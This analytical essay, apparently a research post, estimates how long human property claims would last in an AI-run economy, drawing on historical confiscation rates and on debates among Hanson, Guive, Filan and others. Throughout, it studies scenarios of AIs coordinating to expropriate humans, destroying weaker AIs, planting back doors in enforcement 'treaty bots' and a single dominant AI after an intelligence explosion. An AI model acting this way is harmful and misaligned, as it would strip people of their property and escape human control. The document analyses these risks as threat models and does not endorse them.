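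More copies would not necessarily speed up politics, if Barnett is right that population growth hasn't made wars more frequent. They would still change the balance of power, since Caplan's ems vastly outnumber the humans whose property they might want. Copies of one mind are also likely to reach the same conclusions, so millions of them could change loyalty at once.

On most work, today's AI systems are far less than 1,000 times as fast as humans. In 2026, large language models commonly produce between 50 and 200 tokens, or word fragments, a second. That is roughly 40 to 150 words, while a person speaks two or three, so the models write about 15 to 60 times as fast as people talk. Whole tasks usually speed up by less, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, then wait for a program to run or for a person to approve the next step.

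Barnett expects the speed gap between AI and humans to stay fairly small. Developers can often trade speed for quality, and he noted that many users preferred GPT-4 to the faster GPT-3.5. For the most complex and important decisions, he guesses that AI will settle at no more than 10 to 100 times human speed. His critic thought an economy that doubled every few weeks would need much faster minds to design and build things in time. At a speed-up of 30, a 0.5% annual hazard that ran entirely on the fast clock would have a half-life of 4.6 years instead of seven weeks. If 1% of the hazard ran on the fast clock, the half-life would be 107 years.

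Writing speed is also a poor measure of subjective time. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. This rule works for ems because they reproduce the computation of a human brain. A language model does a different computation, and nobody knows how many of its tokens would correspond to a human day, or whether it experiences time at all.

### Whether fast minds have generations

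Caplan tied the risk to the passing of generations, which makes sense for humans because old rulers die and their successors may feel no loyalty to their promises. Ems need not die, but Hanson thinks they would still have something like generations, because a brain becomes less flexible as it adapts to its surroundings. Within a few subjective centuries, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. At that pace, a calendar year would contain only a handful of generations.

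Ems could also interrupt the process. Hanson estimates that they could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. A city could therefore restart a judge or trustee from a copy made on the day they took office, with the same memories and loyalties. If ems who remembered being human kept returning to power, the separate identity that Caplan fears might develop more slowly. The danger would remain, because the restored judge would still face a changed society, and a ruler who turned against humans could keep returning too.

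For language models, a new generation comes when a developer replaces one model with another, which currently happens every few months. A model changes less between replacements, because using it does not change its parameters. It does not grow old or rigid, though the notes and memories that developers attach to it can accumulate. The pace of replacement depends on research, computing power and training time, so it has no fixed relation to how fast each model thinks. If developers released four new models a year and each brought Caplan's 0.5% risk of expropriation, the risk would be about 2% a year, which would give property claims a half-life of 35 years. But a new model can differ from the last one much more than children differ from their parents, so 0.5% per generation may be too low.

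## Deciding whether the rates apply to humans among AIs

A historical loss rate applies to a new case only if the causes behind it still operate. Most mass seizures in the record happened when a government needed money, found a rich group whose work it could do without, and was strong enough to act. Humans who live on investments in an economy run by AIs would be an even clearer example of such a group. But AIs may not behave like past governments, and writers disagree about whether AIs would have stronger or weaker reasons to respect property.

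### Why AIs might fear the precedent

Hanson, in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, asks why short people don't kill all the tall people. He first answered in 1994 that blond people might be next, and nobody knows where it would end. A majority could also rob any small group, including today's retirees. But the first robbery is hard to organise, so the victims have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Once it succeeds, the next one is easier to organise and everyone has more to fear. Victims who live and trade among the robbers can also hear of the plan early, retaliate, or propose a different target.

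In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values. He thinks humans could be safe among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. He therefore wants ems (emulated human brains) and robots to work, lend and sell through the same institutions as everyone else.

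*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a powerful AI dealing with one human in isolation would steal whenever the property was worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the human might have produced. Under law, a large group has committed to siding with victims, so conspirators have to recruit a majority, measured by power, before anyone reports them. That difficulty and the fear of becoming the next victims could restrain AIs that care nothing for humans.

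But compassion and custom also protect retirees, so their safety doesn't show what law could do alone. The essay suggests looking instead at groups that most people dislike. According to the essay, law probably protects even these groups to some extent in most cases. But the fate of Germany's Jews and Uganda's Asians shows that this protection can fail completely.

A simple calculation shows how much fear would be enough. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If the precedent adds a chance p that the AI will later lose everything, its expected wealth rises only if

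(1 − p) / (1 − s) > 1

which means p < s. The seizure pays only if the humans' share of wealth is larger than the added chance of being next. If humans own half of everything, an AI would need to see a risk above 50% to be deterred. If they own 1%, a risk just above 1% is enough. Any cost of fighting or disruption strengthens the deterrent, as does a dislike of risk. The precedent is therefore a weak deterrent while humans still own most of the world, although AIs may not yet be strong enough to rob them then.

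### Guive's obsolete AIs

Guive gives a more specific reason for AIs to worry. In the AXRP interview, he imagines three grades of AI, called A, B and C, with C the most capable. If the AIs take human property because humans no longer do useful work, the A AIs will notice that they too are likely to become obsolete while still owning their savings, which would put them in the same position as the humans.

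Even if the C AIs were sure that nothing would ever replace them, they would still employ or trade with the others. Filan gives an example where C AIs do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do 40%. If a seizure made the weaker AIs fear for their savings, they might strike or demand higher wages, and the C AIs could lose more than they gained. Filan replies that the C AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Guive thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first. He adds that small, cheap models may always be better for repetitive work, in which case the C AIs would have to replace the ones they destroyed. Both consider it an open question how easily AIs could defend or destroy computers.

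As Guive describes Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AIs with contract and property rights would keep the peace partly because they wanted to buy human labour, for example to maintain data centres. That reason disappears if machines can do all such work more cheaply. Guive's argument is meant for that situation, in which humans live entirely on rents and dividends. It relies on AIs wanting to avoid damage to everyone's confidence in property, rather than the loss of trade with humans. Guive is probably right not to rely on trade, since Uganda's economic dependence on its Asian minority did not protect them, but AIs could more easily ignore a loss that is indirect.

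Guive also thinks AI property rights would give companies a reason to build AIs that share human aims. If an AI could keep its wages, its developer would recover the cost of training it only if the AI wanted to give the developer some of them. Filan objects that a developer who could instil that wish could also make the AI respect humans without property rights. Guive expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align, but expects their successors' values to drift. Property rights would then be a second safeguard for humans after alignment had weakened.

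### Drawing a line around humans

Filan's main objection is that AIs could make one exception and stop there, taking property only from owners who produce nothing. An AI that still did useful work would have no immediate reason to worry.

Guive's reply depends on the A AI expecting to become useless one day. Filan accepts that this is plausible while AI keeps improving, but thinks progress might eventually stop at a best possible design. The last generation of AIs would then have no successors to fear. If earlier generations knew that the last one would take whatever it liked, restraint would protect them less, so the argument could weaken even before progress stopped. Guive answers that changing tastes and ways of organising companies could make even an optimally designed AI obsolete, so there might never be a last generation.

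A seizure could also follow a line other than "useless". *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that any obvious line makes a seizure easier in two ways. Each robber expects the others on its side of the line to join in, so they need less secret planning. Afterwards, if no other line is as clear, the robbery looks like a special case and nobody becomes much more afraid. In the calculation above, a clear line makes p smaller. The line between humans and AIs would be less clear in a society with many kinds of AI and many mixtures of human and machine, and clearer if humans and AIs had separate laws.

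Human treatment of animals is an awkward case for Guive's argument. Filan points out that people who expect powerful AIs could set a good example by not killing pigs, but most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Guive replies that animals neither understand trade nor respect one another's lives, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them. AIs, by contrast, will know from the start that more capable AIs may follow. The distinction is reasonable, but the people who work on AI risk still show that a group can see the argument for restraint and not act on it.

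When a reviewer raised the treatment of animals, Hanson replied that people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants, so ems would be more likely to see humans as their own kind than humans would be to see ems that way. But he conceded that with enough change, ems could come to see humans more as we see animals, even if ems and humans could still talk to each other.

### One coordinated seizure

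Property rights help agents who can't fully trust one another. If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they could agree to take everything from humans, divide it, and never rob anyone again. Each AI could verify that promise, so none would fear being robbed next.

Guive doubts that they could. Even fully rational parties may fail to agree because each has private information, such as its real strength, or because they can't bind their future selves. Some writers suggest that AIs could solve these problems by showing each other their code, but neural networks are opaque, even to the AIs themselves. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. Guive expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not to eliminate these problems.

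He adds that a large gap in organisation is compatible with shared property rights. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people through legal and software systems that a beach ice cream seller may never understand, yet it does not seize his cart. Filan thinks a bigger gap is possible. Language let humans coordinate in a way animals can't, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if no further jump like that existed. He suggests that accurate simulations of other agents might provide one, because an AI could check how a partner would behave before agreeing to anything. Guive thinks humans might be able to join in, perhaps as emulations.

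The number of independent decision-makers probably matters more than the number of AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* notes that three agents with half the world's power could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could. If three AI models ran nearly all the robots, offices and armies, a million copies of each might behave more like three parties than 3 million.

The argument from precedent fails completely if there is only one party, as Guive accepts. He gives a 5–10% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without waiting for more chips. If that produced a single dominant AI, it would have nobody to fear and no need for a property system. A yearly hazard rate describes this danger poorly, because it is closer to a one-time risk during the transition.

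### Whether property law would last at all

Trammell and Patel forecast who would own an automated economy if property survived and wars, splurges and other shocks stopped breaking up fortunes. Because their model assumes this, it gives no evidence that human property would survive.

Zvi thinks the missing conditions are the important ones. Humans would have to remain the main owners, keep control of their investments among minds more capable than their own, and keep a government able to collect taxes. He expects that AIs could coordinate to take human property while still respecting each other's, as societies have done when a group with little power held a large share of the wealth. He also points out that the heavy capital taxes Trammell and Patel recommend are themselves a mild way of not respecting property.

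In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AIs with fantastic abilities would still be controlled by humans and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks it is more realistic that humans would lose control of them. If humans kept control and machines made everything abundant, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably.

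Thompson's second possibility could be harmless. An owner who lost a portfolio and received a generous income for life would have lost a claim but might live better than before. State pensions already work somewhat like this, since they have paid out reliably even though recipients have only a weak legal right to them. Thompson also expects people to go on valuing one another's work and company, so humans might still have jobs. But those jobs would mostly serve other humans, which would give AIs little reason to protect human owners.

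#### A legal system that never changes

The same technology could make property safer than it has ever been. Trammell and Patel suggest that the shocks might disappear if AI made the world permanently more stable, especially if owners never died. An AI may be much easier to commit to a fixed policy than a person is, so an AI trustee could follow a founder's instructions for centuries. Governments with robot armies could also suppress revolutions more easily. An automated court might apply the same rules indefinitely, with no new judges to reinterpret them.

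In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes another way to preserve old promises. Older generations would pay younger ones, by contract, to keep specific loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than trying to prove that every future AI will have benign values.

If such arrangements removed 99% of a 0.5% yearly hazard, the half-life would be about 14,000 years. We can't check that figure against history, because no past society had immortal rulers or automated courts. But a ruler whom nobody can overthrow could still harm owners. Mahmud II took the income of the Ottoman waqfs after he destroyed the Janissaries, the main force that could resist him. A locked-in system would preserve whatever rules were in place when it began, including rules under which humans own nothing. It could therefore make the loss rate far lower than any on record, or make a single early loss permanent.

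### Whether past confiscators suffered for it

If the argument from precedent is right, confiscation should damage the economy of whoever carries it out and spread to people who thought they were safe. History can test both predictions.

The evidence that seizing property damages an economy is mixed. War communism cut farm output severely, Ugandan manufacturing collapsed after the expulsion of the Asians, and large German companies that lost their Jewish managers did worse for years. In all three cases, the state drove out or discouraged people whose work it needed. But English parishes and French districts where the state took more church land later became more productive, though comparing places within a country could miss harm to the whole country. The state could take land from monks and absent landlords without interrupting the harvest because other people did the farming.

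Reputation was a weak restraint too. Governments that defaulted could usually borrow again, and the United States signed many more treaties with Native nations after it expelled the Cherokee. Humans who owned shares in AI companies but did no work in them would resemble the monks more than the peasants. Judging by these cases, AIs that robbed them might lose little economically, which supports Filan's distinction between unproductive owners and others.

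The evidence supports Guive's second prediction better than the first, at least in revolutions. France's revolutionaries took church land in 1789 and then the émigrés' estates, and in 1797 they cancelled two-thirds of the government's debt. Many Russian peasants gained land from the landlords in 1917 but lost control of it to collective farms after 1929. China's peasants kept their newly distributed plots for only a few years. But confiscation did not always spread. The buyers of English monastic land kept it even under a Catholic queen, and the land reforms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan left small farmers as secure owners.

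The fear of being next was therefore often justified, but it rarely stopped the people who stood to gain. English landowners bought seized land from the king, and Russian peasants seized the landlords' fields. Guive could reply that AIs would know this history and plan further ahead than peasants did. But they would also know that in England the people who gained correctly expected the seizures to stop.

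### Dilution: keeping the title and losing the share

Dilution could shrink humans' share of the world's wealth even if nobody took their property. Beren doubts that today's owners could prevent this by buying into every new kind of capital. Index funds hold established companies, but much of the growth may come from new or private firms. Managers also know more about a business than its shareholders do. If AIs start and run the new businesses, they can keep some of the gains, reinvest them, and build up their own capital. Beren argues that even if newcomers captured only 1% of each round of growth, the original owners would eventually be diluted, and that newcomers' actual share has probably been above half.

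Trammell and Patel expect almost the opposite for patient investors. They think the world's wealth will eventually belong to people who start out rich, save nearly everything, bind their heirs to do the same, and follow something close to the Kelly rule. The rule sets how much risk to take to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which balances fast growth against the danger of losing everything. Under simplified conditions, including equal saving rates and equal access to investments, the probability that such investors will own 99% of the world, or any other share below 100%, approaches 1 over time.

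The two models differ mainly in who keeps an AI entrepreneur's profits. Today, founders of new firms become rich and displace older fortunes. Trammell and Patel think this will end when entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down." Beren assumes instead that AIs can act independently and accumulate wealth.

We can represent the disagreement with a single number, ℓ, the fraction of the gains on human-owned capital that AIs keep. Suppose humans own everything at first. Each time the economy doubles, £100 of human wealth grows to £200 minus £100ℓ, so the human share of wealth is multiplied by 1 − ℓ/2.

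| Gains that AIs keep | Human share after 10 doublings | After 24 doublings | Growth in human wealth after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Trammell and Patel) | 100% | 100% | 17 million-fold |
| 1% | 95% | 89% | 15 million-fold |
| 10% | 60% | 29% | 5 million-fold |
| 50% (close to Beren's view) | 6% | 0.1% | 17,000-fold |

The table assumes that neither humans nor AIs spend any of their wealth. With a 1% leak, the human share would take about 138 doublings to halve. With a 50% leak, humans would own almost none of the total wealth after 24 doublings, but they would still be thousands of times richer than when they started.

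People also differ widely from the average. According to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans own no shares, and the poorer half have about half their wealth in real estate, mainly their homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Private firms, which most small investors can't buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Many people could therefore fall behind even if humans as a group kept pace.

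The risks of dilution and expropriation also trade off against each other. Giving AIs property rights may make them less likely to seize human wealth, but it lets them keep what they earn. Guive expects AIs to own most property eventually, whatever the law is, because they will earn more than humans and invest their earnings. As the human share falls, AIs have less to gain from taking it. In the 50% row, humans own 6% of the world after ten doublings, so a 6% chance of losing their own property next would deter AIs from taking the human share. But owners with 6% of the world's wealth may have little influence over its laws.

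### A worked judgement

The calculation below estimates the yearly chance that a human owner's claim will be seized. It leaves out dilution and uses rough values that readers can replace with their own.

The starting rate of 0.5% a year is within the 0.4% to 0.8% range for large estates in developing countries and above the 0.15% rate for national stock markets. A plausible range is 0.15% to 0.8%.

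Suppose AIs think 30 times as fast as humans, but only 10% of the risk to property scales with their speed because humans still control most lawmaking. The risk per calendar year would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times the original rate. The multiplier would be 1 if none of the risk scaled with AI speed, and 1,000 if all of it did and AIs thought 1,000 times as fast as humans.

**Downward adjustment for shared law.** Guive guesses that the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement is 5–10% if AIs have property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. Seizure of property is a different outcome, but his guess is a rough guide to the size of the effect, so the central estimate halves the rate. The range runs from no reduction to a tenfold reduction.

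**Upward adjustment for weak owners.** Native nations in the United States lost land at 1.1% a year, Irish Catholics at 2.3% and Māori at 3.3%, or about two to seven times the starting rate. The central estimate multiplies the starting rate by four. That may be too much, since all three groups are well known because they lost so heavily. The multiplier ranges from one (no increase) to seven.

The central estimate is then

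0.5% × 3.9 × ½ × 4 = 3.9% a year

which gives a half-life of 18 years and a 14% chance that a claim survives for 50 years. The next table changes one choice at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Choice | Range | Half-life at the safest value | Half-life at the most dangerous value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.15% to 0.8% a year | 59 years | 11 years |
| Clock | × 1 to × 1,000 | 69 years | 25 days |
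| Shared law | ÷ 10 to no reduction | 89 years | 9 years |
| Weak owners | No increase to × 7 | 71 years | 10 years |

The choice of clock changes the answer by a factor of 1,000, while each of the other choices changes it by a factor of five to ten. Changing the clock would mostly raise the risk, because the central estimate already assumes that humans keep control of most lawmaking. Allowing separately for Guive's 5–10% chance of an intelligence explosion, and assuming that nothing survived it, would lower the 50-year survival rate only from 14% to about 13%.

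Only a truly locked-in legal system could matter as much as the clock. If it cut the risk 1,000-fold instead of tenfold, the half-life would be almost 9,000 years. The choices also depend on one another. If AIs ran the courts and legislatures, more of the risk would move to the fast clock, and the AIs would also decide whether human owners had any protection.
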